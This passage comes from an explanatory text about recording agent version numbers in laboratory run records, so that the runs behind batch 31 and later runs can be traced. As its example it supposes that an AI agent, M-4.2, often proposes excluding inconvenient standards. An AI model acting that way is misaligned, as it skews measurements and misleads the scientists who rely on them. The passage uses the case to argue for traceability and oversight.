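The missing version would also cause problems beyond batch 31. Suppose the laboratory later discovers that M-4.2 often proposes excluding inconvenient standards. It could search for the runs M-4.2 requested and examine those first, but only if each record included the version. Otherwise, it would have to go through every run requested by any version of the agent.
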